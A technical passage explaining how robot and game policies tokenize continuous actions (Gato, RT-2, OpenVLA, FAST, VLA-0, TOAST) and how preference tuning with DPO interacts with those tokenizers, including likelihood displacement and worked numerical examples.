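Most of VPT's actions were already discrete because Minecraft players press keys. A robot arm's movements are continuous distances and angles, which policies modelled on language models convert into tokens using a fixed procedure called a tokenizer. The choice of tokenizer determines what the policy's likelihoods refer to, and therefore what DPO or a KL penalty compares.

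Encoding one command by hand shows how the schemes differ. Suppose an arm can move its hand up to 20 mm per step along each axis. A recorded command moves it 6 mm forward, 2 mm to the right and 1 mm up, with no rotation and the gripper open. Dividing each movement by its limit, with left counted as positive, gives

$$(0.30,\ -0.10,\ 0.05,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 1).$$

### Gato: 1,024 equal bins

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) introduced Gato, DeepMind's 1.2-billion-parameter model, which plays Atari games, captions images and stacks blocks with a real robot arm. Images enter as patches of pixels, while text, button presses and continuous values become integers. Text uses the integers from 0 to 31,999, and continuous values use the next 1,024.

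For actions, Gato divides the range from −1 to 1 into 1,024 equal bins. The value 0.30 lies 65% of the way along this range, and $0.65 \times 1{,}024 = 665.6$, so it falls in bin 665 (counting from zero) and becomes token 32,665. If the gripper is treated as one more continuous value, the whole command becomes

32665, 32460, 32537, 32512, 32512, 32512, 33023.

Gato also uses mu-law companding, a formula from audio coding that squeezes large values together:

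$$F(x) = \text{sgn}(x)\, \frac{\log(100|x| + 1)}{\log(256 \times 100 + 1)}.$$

A reading of 2.0 becomes 0.522 and a reading of 2.1 becomes 0.527, two bins apart, while 100 and 100.1 share a bin. The bins are narrower near zero, like VPT's mouse bins. But Gato applies the formula only to observations, such as joint readings. Actions in all of its environments already lie between −1 and 1 and need no companding, according to an appendix. Companding the example would put 0.30 in bin 685 instead of 665.

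Gato generates the seven tokens one at a time, each conditioned on the ones before, so the command's log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, as in JARVIS-VLA. The training loss includes only text and action tokens, so the model is not trained to predict future camera images.

### RT-2 and OpenVLA: borrowing a language model's vocabulary

Gato trained a new network on all its data, whereas *RT-2* (2023) fine-tuned existing vision-language models to control a robot, which made it an early vision-language-action model. RT-2 divides each continuous dimension into 256 equal bins and writes an action as eight integers: one that can end the episode, six for movement and rotation, and one for the gripper. With a leading 0 for "continue", the example becomes "0 166 115 134 128 128 128 255". *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), which trained RT-2 on data from many robots, gives the sample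 action "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", which has seven numbers although the same passage describes eight dimensions.

Each integer must still be assigned a token. One of RT-2's base models already had suitable number tokens. For the other, PaLM-E, the developers overwrote the 256 least frequently used tokens in the vocabulary. When RT-2 controls a robot, it samples only from valid action tokens, so it cannot respond to a command such as "pick up the can" with ordinary text.

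This restriction matters for preference tuning. Suppose the model gives bin 166 a probability of 0.20 and gives ordinary words 0.20 in total. With the words excluded, the robot picks bin 166 with probability $0.20/0.80 = 0.25$. DPO computed over the full vocabulary could raise the bin's probability from 0.20 to 0.25 just by reducing the words' probability to zero. That would produce a log-ratio of 0.22 without changing the robot's behaviour. A well-trained policy probably gives words very little probability, but computing the likelihoods of the tuned and reference policies over action tokens alone removes the problem.

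*OpenVLA* (2024) kept the 256 bins but spread them between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data, so that a few extreme movements don't stretch every bin. If 98% of forward movements in the example lie between −10 and 10 mm, then 6 mm lies 80% of the way along and falls in bin 204 instead of 166. Each bin is half as wide, at 0.08 mm, but all movements beyond 10 mm fall in the last bin. OpenVLA's base model reserves only 100 tokens for new uses, so OpenVLA overwrites the 256 least used tokens. The policy outputs seven tokens per step and omits RT-2's termination number.

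### FAST: encoding a second of movement at once

Binning produces long sequences. Two arms with seven numbers each, controlled 50 times a second, need 700 tokens for one second of movement. In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) argue that redundancy is the deeper problem. Two steps 20 milliseconds apart are nearly identical, so a policy can predict most tokens by copying the previous value, and training does little to improve it beyond that. They trained a small model to draw a smooth curve through four given points and varied the number of steps along the curve from 25 to 800. The underlying curves stayed the same, but the predictions got worse as the number of steps increased, until the model just repeated its first value.

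FAST therefore encodes an action chunk, usually one second long, as a whole. It first scales each dimension so that the 1st and 99th percentiles become −1 and 1. It then applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG also uses and which rewrites a series of values as a sum of waves:

$$C_k = c_k \sum_{n=0}^{H-1} x_n \cos\left(\frac{\pi(2n+1)k}{2H}\right), \qquad c_0 = \sqrt{1/H}, \quad c_k = \sqrt{2/H} \text{ for } k \geq 1.$$

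$C_0$ captures the average, $C_1$ the overall drift, and later coefficients capture faster changes. Suppose the arm slows as it approaches a cup, moving 6, 5, 4 and 3 mm forward in four steps. With OpenVLA's range of 10 mm, the scaled values are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and the coefficients are 0.90, 0.22, 0 and 0.02. FAST multiplies these by 10 and rounds them to 9, 2, 0 and 0. Decoding these integers gives movements of 5.8, 5.0, 4.0 and 3.2 mm.

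If the arm also moves a steady 2 mm to the right, the sideways coefficients are −4, 0, 0, 0. FAST lists the lowest frequency of every dimension first, then the next lowest, so the two dimensions become

9, −4, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.

Finally, byte-pair encoding (BPE), which many language models use to build word pieces, merges frequent runs of integers into single tokens. The result might be the three tokens [9 −4], [2] and [0 0 0 0 0]. Pertsch and colleagues used a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens for individual datasets. They also released FAST+, a general tokenizer built from a million chunks, with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens.

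FAST reduced the average from 700 tokens per second to 53 on the 50 Hz shirt-folding data, from 140 to 28 on the 20 Hz table-clearing data, and only from 35 to 20 on a 5 Hz dataset. Policies trained on plain bins made no progress at table clearing or shirt folding, while policies trained with FAST learned both. Without the BPE step, performance fell but stayed above that of plain bins, so the DCT accounts for much of the gain.

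Later tokenizers often replace the fixed transform with a learned one. *FASTer* (2025) trains a neural network to represent a chunk as entries in learned tables. *M²Tok* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate tables for different parts of the action representation and reports an average reconstruction error of 0.0024 on simulated two-armed tasks, compared with 0.0055 for FAST.

### VLA-0: numbers written as text

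In *VLA-0*, Goyal, Hadfield and colleagues (2025) added no action tokens. They prompted a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to output actions as integers separated by spaces, and fine-tuned it on demonstrations. With a range from 0 to 1,000, the example command becomes "650 450 525 500 500 500 1000", and a finer scale requires only longer numbers.

VLA-0 succeeded in 94.7% of trials on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The best competitor without large-scale robot pretraining reached 93.3%. Reducing the range from 1,000 levels to 250 lowered VLA-0's score to 93.2%, and extending it to 4,000 gave 94.2%, so the extra precision did not help here.

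The text's log-likelihood is again a sum over tokens, but the number of tokens that differ between two targets doesn't reflect the distance between them. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, changing 650 to 649 changes two tokens and moves the target by 0.04 mm, while changing 650 to 950 changes one token and moves it by 12 mm.

At each step, VLA-0's simulated robot executes the average of its current prediction and earlier predictions for the same moment. Without averaging, success fell by 2.7 points to 92.0%, though the paper's table prints the drop as 2.0. The executed movement may match none of the sampled strings, so its likelihood isn't the likelihood of any one string. DPO on strings would tune the predictions that go into the average. Goyal and colleagues didn't use averaging on the real robot, which avoids this mismatch.

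| Scheme | Encoding of 6 mm forward | Largest rounding error in the example | What the computed likelihood refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gato | Bin 665 of 1,024 | 0.02 mm | One combination of bins |
| RT-2 | Bin 166 of 256 | 0.08 mm | One combination of bins |
| OpenVLA | Bin 204 of 256 | 0.04 mm inside the percentile range | One combination of bins |
| FAST | Part of 9, 2, 0, 0 | About 0.2 mm | One token sequence for a rounded chunk |
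| VLA-0 | "650" | 0.02 mm | One string of text |

### From bins to densities

A probability for a bin may seem quite different from a density over exact distances, but the two are closely related. If the density $p(a \mid s)$ changes little within a bin of width $\Delta$, the bin's probability is approximately

$$P(k \mid s) \approx p(a_k \mid s)\, \Delta,$$

where $a_k$ is the bin's centre. The tuned policy and the reference use the same bins, so the width cancels in the log-ratio:

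$$\log \frac{P_\theta(k \mid s)}{P_{\text{ref}}(k \mid s)} \approx \log \frac{p_\theta(a_k \mid s)\, \Delta}{p_{\text{ref}}(a_k \mid s)\, \Delta} = \log \frac{p_\theta(a_k \mid s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a_k \mid s)}.$$

Suppose the density at 6 mm is 0.8 per mm under the tuned policy and 0.4 under the reference. With RT-2's 256 bins, the probabilities are 0.125 and 0.0625. With 1,024 bins, they are 0.031 and 0.016. The log-ratio is $\log 2 = 0.69$ in both cases because the bin width cancels. With seven dimensions, the product of the widths cancels too. Bins can also be unequal, because each log-ratio compares two probabilities for the same bin. Binning alone therefore does not break DPO. Without a reference policy, a loss that compared the raw log-probabilities of two actions would favour actions in wide bins.

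The approximation fails when almost all of a policy's probability lies within one bin. The density can keep growing, but the bin's probability cannot exceed 1, as with VPT's mouse bins. Binning can also lower a KL divergence but never raise it, because it discards differences within each bin.

Binning removes the distance between actions from the training loss. Behaviour cloning with tokens uses cross-entropy, which is the negative log-probability of the recorded token. Suppose the recorded action is RT-2's bin 166 and a policy gives it probability 0.5. The loss is 0.69 whether the other 0.5 goes to bin 167, 0.16 mm away, or to bin 66, 15.6 mm away. The DPO loss also ignores distance, because it uses only the probabilities of the two recorded sequences.

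Exact-match accuracy can therefore mislead. *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA* (2026) fine-tuned OpenVLA on a wider range of instructions. The share of predictions in exactly the right bin fell slightly, while the share within five bins of it rose significantly. Both measures compare predictions with recorded actions, so they don't establish that the robot completed more tasks, but many of the near misses were probably harmless.

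The network can also learn which bins are close, because neighbouring bins tend to be correct in similar situations. Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues examined the vectors that two trained policies use to score their bins in *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026). For 88% of bins in one policy and all bins in the other, the most similar bin was a direct neighbour. Similarity fell to chance level at a distance of about 45 bins. Encoding distance explicitly, by giving some credit to bins near the recorded one and limiting overconfident scores, raised task success by only 2.1 points.

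### When one token changes the whole chunk

Changing one of OpenVLA's tokens by one bin moves one coordinate at one time step by 0.08 mm. In the FAST example, changing the first coefficient from 9 to 10 adds 0.5 mm to all four forward movements. Changing the second from 2 to 3 adds 0.65 mm to the first movement and subtracts 0.65 mm from the last, with smaller changes in between. Replacing a token with one that contains a different number of integers is worse, because every later coefficient moves into the wrong slot. If [9 −4] becomes [9], the chunk also ends up one number short.

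With FAST, the log-ratio of the whole sequence is still well defined, since both policies use the same tokenizer, but its individual terms no longer correspond to moments in time. A rater might dislike a jolt halfway through a chunk. With binned actions, DPO could in principle lower the probability of the few tokens for that moment, but FAST spreads the jolt over several coefficients that also shape the rest of the movement. FAST puts low frequencies first because Pertsch and colleagues found that this made the robot's behaviour more stable, but this order also means that an early token affects the predictions of all later ones.

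Rounding can also erase the difference that a preference label is about. Adding 0.1 mm to each forward movement in the example changes the first scaled coefficient from 9.0 to 9.2, which still rounds to 9. The two motions then have the same tokens, and the margin between them is zero whatever the policy learns. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ActionPiece*, point out that tokenization can also exaggerate or reverse small differences, because each motion has its own reconstruction error. For reconstructed motions $\hat{x}_i$ and $\hat{x}_j$ with errors $e_i$ and $e_j$,

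$$\hat{x}_j - \hat{x}_i = (x_j - x_i) + (e_j - e_i).$$

Even when a tokenizer's average error is low, it can obscure the difference between two motions if its errors are as large as that difference. A tokenizer trained to preserve which motions are close and which are far apart beat the strongest alternative by 1.1 points on LIBERO and by 4.5 on a version with unfamiliar disturbances. Preference pairs need a similar check. Developers can decode both items in a pair and see whether the difference the rater noticed is still there.

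### Several token sequences for one motion

With plain bins, each rounded action has exactly one token sequence, but merging can allow more than one. In the two-dimensional FAST example, the integers 9, −4, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 could become [9 −4] [2] [0 0 0 0 0] or, if the vocabulary also contains [−4 2], [9] [−4 2] [0 0 0 0 0]. Both sequences decode to the same motion.

The probability of the motion $q$ is the sum over all its token sequences, so the probability of any one sequence $t$ understates it. Write $s(t \mid q)$ for the share of the motion's probability that goes to $t$. Then $\pi(t) = P(q)\, s(t \mid q)$, and

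$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t)} = \log \frac{P_\theta(q)}{P_{\text{ref}}(q)} + \log \frac{s_\theta(t \mid q)}{s_{\text{ref}}(t \mid q)}.$$

DPO gets the right log-ratio despite the understatement only if tuning leaves the shares unchanged, which makes the last term zero. Suppose the reference gives the two sequences probabilities 0.06 and 0.04, and tuning changes them to 0.09 and 0.01. The log-ratio of the first sequence is 0.41, as if the motion had become more likely, but the two probabilities still sum to 0.10, so the robot makes the motion exactly as often as before.

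In *TOAST*, Shirai, Motoda and colleagues (2026) used this redundancy to train policies. FAST always encodes a given motion as the same token sequence, so a policy trained on few demonstrations may memorize token patterns unrelated to movement. TOAST finds up to 64 sequences for each motion and samples one at every training step. The researchers compared it with an otherwise identical version that always used the same sequence for a given motion. They trained three policies per setting and tested each policy 2,000 times on LIBERO.

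| Tokenizer | Success with all the data | Success with 1/16 of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain 256-bin | 89.5% | 37.8% |
| FAST, rebuilt with 512 tokens | 92.4% | 34.4% |
| TOAST, one fixed sequence | 90.9% | 36.0% |
| TOAST, sampled sequences | 91.4% | 42.8% |

Sampling made little difference with the full dataset but added 6.8 points with a sixteenth of it. On four real-robot tasks with 60 to 200 demonstrations each, it raised average success by 15.8 points, to 50.8%. Shirai and colleagues caution that the robot tasks also differed from the simulation in other ways, so scarce data may not explain the whole gain.

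They also measured how much the policy's loss rose when they replaced the usual sequence with an equivalent one. The increase was large after ordinary training and close to zero after TOAST. An ordinary FAST policy therefore probably gives most of a motion's probability to one sequence, so that sequence's likelihood only slightly understates the motion's before preference tuning begins. A TOAST policy spreads the probability across equivalent sequences. If 64 sequences shared it equally, the likelihood of one would understate that of the motion by a factor of 64, or 4.2 nats. Summing over all likely sequences would correct this but would require evaluating each one. Sampling a new sequence at each DPO step would take less computation and should keep training from favouring one of them, but Shirai and colleagues tested only imitation.

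### Do discrete actions control robots well enough?

Discrete actions give an exact likelihood, but this is little use if they make the robot clumsy, as early evidence suggested. *A System for Morphology-Task Generalization via Unified Representation and Behavior Distillation* (2022) used Gato's companding constants and 1,024 bins for simulated bodies of different shapes, and found that predicting continuous values worked better. Poria, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models*, summarize the case for continuous outputs: binning introduces rounding error, and generating tokens one by one limits robots to about 3–5 predictions a second, too slow for fast control. Diffusion policies produce a whole chunk of actions at once and preserve fine movement, but they need more computation to train.

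Yi and colleagues tested the rounding argument by attaching different output heads to the same kind of network and training them on the same mixture of eight robot datasets. The discrete heads divided each coordinate into 512 equal bins. The regression heads predicted a chunk of 24 time steps in one pass, while the flow heads refined it over several. An additional autoregressive head generated the time steps in order. The comparison below uses RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks.

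| Head | Success on RoboCasa | Likelihood of a chunk |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous regression | 38.8% | None; it outputs a single chunk |
| Continuous flow | 52.7% | Costly to compute |
| Discrete regression | 27.1%, or 49.2% with guidance | Exact |
| Discrete autoregressive | 42.8%, or 48.3% with guidance | Exact |
| Discrete flow | 52.3%, or 53.9% with guidance | Requires summing over refinement paths |

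Guidance sharpens a policy's choices by comparing its predictions with and without the observation. At the strength used here, the new probability of bin $k$ is proportional to $P(k \mid o)^3 / P(k \mid \varnothing)^2$, where $o$ is the observation and $\varnothing$ its absence. If two bins have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 with the observation and 0.5 each without it, guidance changes their probabilities to about 0.77 and 0.23.

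The best discrete and continuous results are 1.2 points apart, which is too close to name a winner but shows that 512 bins were precise enough for these tasks. Yi and colleagues also trained separate policies from scratch on four simpler simulated tasks and tested the larger models on three real ones, including opening pen caps, and again found discrete heads competitive. On RoboCasa, discrete regression beats continuous regression only with guidance and trails by 11.7 points without it, so their claim that it consistently does better needs a qualification.

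Yi and colleagues attribute the weakness of discrete regression to factorization error, because the head chooses every coordinate at every step independently, as an early version of VPT did with buttons. If an arm can pass a cup on either side, the head may start left and continue right. Guidance reduces this error by making one option dominate, and discrete flow reduces it by letting later passes correct earlier ones. Average prediction error did not consistently track task success, so a tokenizer with lower reconstruction error won't necessarily make a robot more successful at its tasks. Xu and colleagues reported that reconstruction error and task success improved together for M²Tok, but they changed the tokenizer, while Yi and colleagues mostly compared heads.

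The same study found no benefit from FAST. With discrete flow, FAST reached 46.2% on RoboCasa, against 53.9% for equal bins. Pertsch and colleagues did find a benefit, but their policies generated tokens in sequence and could rely on copying the previous one, whereas discrete flow predicts all positions in parallel. Control frequency probably matters too. On LIBERO, at 10 actions a second, plain bins came within 3 points of FAST with full data and beat it with a sixteenth of the data.

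Generating tokens one at a time still slows a policy down, though less than it used to. Pertsch and colleagues needed about 750 milliseconds to generate one second of movement with FAST, against 100 for the diffusion version of the same robot policy, π0, but the FAST version matched the diffusion version's performance with a fifth of the training computation. Shirai and colleagues later generated one-second chunks in 168 milliseconds on the same type of graphics card. The robot can execute one chunk while the policy computes the next, so making 3–5 predictions a second need not limit it to 3–5 movements a second. But because each chunk is chosen in advance, the robot can't adjust it if a cup slips halfway through.

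Discrete flow, the best-performing discrete head, is an awkward choice for preference tuning. It outputs tokens, but the probability of its final chunk depends on every sequence of intermediate chunks that could have led there, so it lacks the simple likelihood that makes tokens attractive for DPO. Discrete regression and the autoregressive head keep that likelihood but score about 5 points lower on RoboCasa. Even with these heads, the likelihood has to describe the policy that moves the robot, so if guidance is used, both the tuned and the reference probabilities must be computed after sharpening. Yi and colleagues' discrete regression head also always picks the most probable bin, so DPO could raise the margin considerably without changing any movement, as long as the same bins remained the most probable.

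Hybrid models widen this gap. Poria and colleagues describe policies that first learn from discrete tokens and then gain a separate continuous component that produces the movements. Developers can still compute the exact likelihood of such a model's tokens, but those tokens no longer control the arm.

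## What happens when two action sequences are nearly identical

Two attempts to walk to the same door may share almost every key press, and two robot motions may differ by a couple of millimetres. The more similar the two items in a preference pair are, the harder it is for a policy to make one more likely without also making the other more likely. This can cause likelihood displacement, as in the cactus example. Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement over a whole dataset, as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred items while the preference loss also falls.

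The lost probability goes to other outputs. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if those outputs are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. For a computer-use agent, displacement is benign if the probability moves to a click two pixels away that still hits the same button, but catastrophic if it moves to a click on the neighboring Delete button. Their experiments and the follow-ups below used language models, so any conclusion about mouse movements or robot arms is an inference from how the loss works.

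### One word preferred to another

Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to a single prompt and two one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model answered whether it agreed. They briefly fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the preferred token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten such runs.

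| Model | Preferred / dispreferred | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |

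Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long responses or interference between training examples. None of these explains a fall from 0.85 to 0.01 on one prompt with one-token answers. The change in the last row is large but benign, because the model still agrees with the statement. The catastrophic cases came from pairs of answers with similar meanings.

The explanation lies in how a language model scores tokens. Its last layer stores an output embedding $W_z$, a list of numbers, for each token $z$. The token's score is the inner product of $W_z$ with the hidden state, the network's internal summary of the text so far. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, which changes the score of every token in proportion to

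$$W_z \cdot (W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}).$$

Suppose the embeddings have two coordinates, one for negativity and one for mildness, with No at (2, 1), Never at (3, −1) and Yes at (−2, 1). No minus Never is (−1, 2). Adding this to the hidden state changes the score of Yes by 4, No by 0 and Never by −5. If the probabilities were 0.85 for No, 0.10 for Yes and 0.05 for Never, No falls to 0.13 and Yes rises to 0.87. The loss still falls, because the margin between No and Never has grown by 5. Subtracting Never removed the negativity that the two words share, which is most of what separates No from Yes.

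If all the embeddings were at right angles to each other, the same step would raise the score of No, lower the score of Never and leave the score of Yes unchanged. Displacement therefore depends on how the embeddings overlap. Training also changes the embeddings, which the analysis by Razin and colleagues includes but this example does not.

### A similarity score for whole responses

For longer responses, the hidden states matter too. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the dispreferred one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

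$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2.$$

The score is zero if the two sums are equal and strongly negative if they are at right angles. Razin and colleagues tested the score by using it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot answers, and then training models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more the log-probability of its preferred responses fell, though it rose in the groups with the lowest scores.

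Displacement can be harmful when DPO is used to train chat models to refuse unsafe requests. In one experiment, the models generated both responses in each pair, and in over 70% of the pairs both were refusals. DPO reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores made both models refuse more often than before training. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates dropped again when more pairs were kept.

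This filtering used a length-adjusted score, because a long dispreferred response adds terms to $H_l$, almost all of which raise the score. Action chunks of equal length would avoid that bias. But a cloned robot policy that attempts the same task twice will often succeed both times or fail both times, much as the chat models often refused twice, so a motor dataset could easily contain many risky, nearly identical pairs.

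### Pairs with few differing tokens

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed a modified loss called DPO-Positive in *Smaug* (2024). According to *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), they saw that DPO can lose accuracy on pairs with a small edit distance (few changes are needed to turn one response into the other), and added a term that keeps log-likelihoods high in such cases.

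Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict displacement on UltraFeedback. At almost every level of edit distance, the preferred responses became more likely. The two findings may be compatible, because edit distance ignores meaning. Adding the word "not" is a tiny edit, but the model may represent the two sentences quite differently. Counting the key presses that differ between two game recordings has the same weakness, since one different press can open a door or do nothing.

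In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiplied the dispreferred log-ratio by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1, so that training reduces the dispreferred response's probability less. They point to UltraFeedback pairs whose answers are nearly the same. In one pair, both answers are the single word "Female," which is harmless under DPO because the margin between identical answers is always zero. In another, the answers differ only in whether they mention that Dan is the protagonist, and the margin can grow while both answers become less likely. For 71.4% of test pairs, they found that a training step that made the dispreferred response less likely would also make the preferred one less likely.

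With DPO-Shift at $f = 0.95$, a Llama 3 model gave the tokens of held-out preferred responses a typical probability of about 1 in 4.5, compared with 1 in 19 after ordinary DPO. However, the margin between preferred and rejected responses was smaller. The effect on chat quality was modest and irregular. On a ten-point benchmark, DPO scored 6.51, while DPO-Shift scored 6.74 with $f = 0.9$, 6.44 with 0.95 and 6.12 with 0.5.

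*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) compares several fixes on Pythia-410M, a small language model. The paper's own method weakens the term for the dispreferred response once that response is already very unlikely. Cal-DPO pulls the implied rewards towards fixed targets, and IPO sets a target for the margin. All changes are in nats.

| Method | Change in margin | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
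|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

The methods with the largest margins did the most damage to everything else, so the margin alone is a poor measure of progress. DPO-Shift barely helped here, perhaps because its benefit depends on $f$ and on the model. Displacement varied widely. On the same data, DPO lowered LLaMA-7B's log-probability for the preferred responses by only 0.06 nats.

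Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the KL penalty. They prove that the DPO loss is the same whether the penalty covers every possible response or only those in the preference data. When it covers only those in the data, and some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, the optimal policy gives every response in the data at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its reference probability. Their alternative, SquaredPO, divides $\beta$ by the response's probability ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so $\beta$ grows as a preferred response becomes less likely.

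In one experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO or SquaredPO to summarize Reddit posts, and its summaries were compared with those of the untuned model. The DPO model won 51.8% of comparisons after one pass through the data but only 34.7% after four, while the SquaredPO model stayed near 51%. Under DPO, 99.6% of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first pass became even less likely in every later pass. Stopping early would have avoided most of the harm in this experiment.

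### A joystick pushed past its target

Continuous actions can produce a purer form of the same problem. Suppose a policy controls a joystick axis that runs from −1 to 1 by outputting a Gaussian with a trainable mean $\mu$ and a fixed standard deviation $s = 0.05$. In some situation the reference policy's mean is 0.51, and a rater prefers a position of 0.52 to one of 0.50.

The log-density of an action $a$ is $-(a-\mu)^2/(2s^2)$ plus a constant. When one log-ratio is subtracted from the other, the $\mu^2$ terms cancel:

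$$m = \frac{(a_w - a_l)(\mu - \mu_{\text{ref}})}{s^2} = \frac{0.02\,(\mu - 0.51)}{0.0025} = 8(\mu - 0.51).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the scaled margin $\beta m$ is $0.8(\mu - 0.51)$. It increases linearly with the mean $\mu$, so the loss keeps falling as $\mu$ increases, even past 0.52.

| Mean | Scaled margin | Implied preference for 0.52 | Change in log-density of 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0 | 50.0% | 0 |
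| 0.52 | 0.008 | 50.2% | +0.02 |
| 0.53 | 0.016 | 50.4% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.072 | 51.8% | −1.3 |
| 1.00 | 0.392 | 59.7% | −46.1 |
| 1.76 | 1 | 73.1% | −307.5 |

The policy fits the preferred action best at a mean of 0.52, but by then the loss has hardly changed and the gradient is almost as strong as at the start. Reaching a scaled margin of 1 takes a mean of 1.76, which is well beyond the joystick's limit, so the character runs at full speed even though the rater asked for a change of only 0.02. At that mean, the log-probability of the preferred action has fallen by about 307 nats and that of the dispreferred action by about 317. The difference of 10 nats, multiplied by $\beta$, gives the margin of 1.

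The implied KL penalty does not prevent this. The policy's implied reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio, which is linear in $a$ when the two Gaussians have the same spread. Training on the pair therefore makes the implied reward increase with stick position over the whole range. If the true reward rose by 1 for every 0.02 of stick movement, a mean of 1.76 would exactly maximize reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The error comes from extrapolating a comparison between two nearby positions to all the others.

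Closer pairs need larger shifts. To reach a scaled margin of $c$, the mean must move by

$$\mu - \mu_{\text{ref}} = \frac{c\, s^2}{\beta\,(a_w - a_l)}.$$

For a preferred position of 0.60 and a dispreferred one of 0.40, a scaled margin of 1 requires the mean to shift by only 0.125, to 0.635, and the preferred action gains 1.4 nats. The gradient on the mean is proportional to the gap between the two actions, so close pairs also move the mean less at each step. A short training run may therefore end before the overshoot becomes serious.

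Other pairs can stop the mean from drifting, but not always at the right value. Suppose the data also contains a pair that prefers 0.52 to 0.54. Its margin is $-8(\mu - 0.51)$, the negative of the first pair's margin, so the combined loss is lowest at 0.51. The mean stays where it started, even though 0.52 is the preferred action in both pairs. If the spread is also trainable, the policy can satisfy both pairs by centring on 0.52 and becoming extremely narrow. Scaled margins of about 1 on both pairs require a spread of 0.0045, less than a tenth of the original, and the loss keeps falling as the spread shrinks further.

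### Neighbouring bins and repeated keys

Dividing the joystick's range into bins does not necessarily help. A softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, can reproduce the Gaussian's shape. If a bin centred at $x$ has the output embedding $(x, -x^2/2)$ and the hidden state is $(\mu, 1)/s^2$, the bin's score is

$$\frac{x\mu - x^2/2}{s^2},$$

which equals the Gaussian log-density up to a constant that is the same for every bin. Preferring one bin to the bin below it then pushes $\mu$ upwards, and probability moves through the higher bins until it reaches the last one.

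A real policy learns its own embeddings, and Yi and colleagues found that nearby bins tend to have similar ones, up to a distance of about 45 bins. Suppose, as a simplification, that the embeddings lie along an arc with 2 degrees between neighbours, so bins 45 apart are at right angles. A step along the difference between two neighbouring bins' embeddings raises the score of the preferred bin in proportion to $\sin 1° = 0.017$, and the score of a bin about 45 places higher in proportion to $\sin 90° = 1$, which is 57 times as much.

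Adjacent bins may therefore behave like No and Never, because their embeddings share most of their content, which cancels in the subtraction. This is an inference from the geometry, and neither Razin and colleagues nor Yi and colleagues tested it with DPO on motor actions. Real embeddings have many more dimensions than the arc, and training also adjusts the two bins' embeddings, which directly helps raise the preferred bin's probability. If the probability moves only one or two bins, the displacement is harmless. Developers can check this by tracking both the policy's average movement and the margin during tuning.

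DPO can make a policy repeat a key press too often. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that, when a policy scores a sequence only by how often each token occurs, DPO moves probability towards sequences made up entirely of the tokens that most distinguish the preferred sequence from the rejected one. Suppose a policy chooses among forward, jump and attack with equal probability, and a rater prefers "forward, forward, jump" to "forward, forward, attack". By the time the margin reaches 4, the probability of the preferred sequence has fallen from 0.037 to 0.012, and the probability of "jump, jump, jump" has risen from 0.037 to 0.65. This extreme result is unlikely in practice because a policy that sees the screen can learn when to jump, but a milder version could occur when frames look similar.

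### Why shared beginnings cancel in text but not in games

If two written answers begin with the same 20 tokens and then diverge, the model predicts each of those tokens from the same preceding text in both answers. Each one therefore adds the same log-ratio to both sums, so it drops out of the margin and its gradient cancels. Identical words after the first difference don't cancel, because they follow different text. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) outlines a version of DPO that relies on the shared opening canceling. An editor replaces a faulty span in the model's reasoning, and the original and replacement spans form a pair that follows the same text. The paper leaves a systematic comparison to future work.

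A game policy predicts key presses from the screen. Suppose both players hold down the forward key for 100 steps, but in one recording the pillar is three pixels further left. Each of those steps adds to the margin

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s^w)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s^l)},$$

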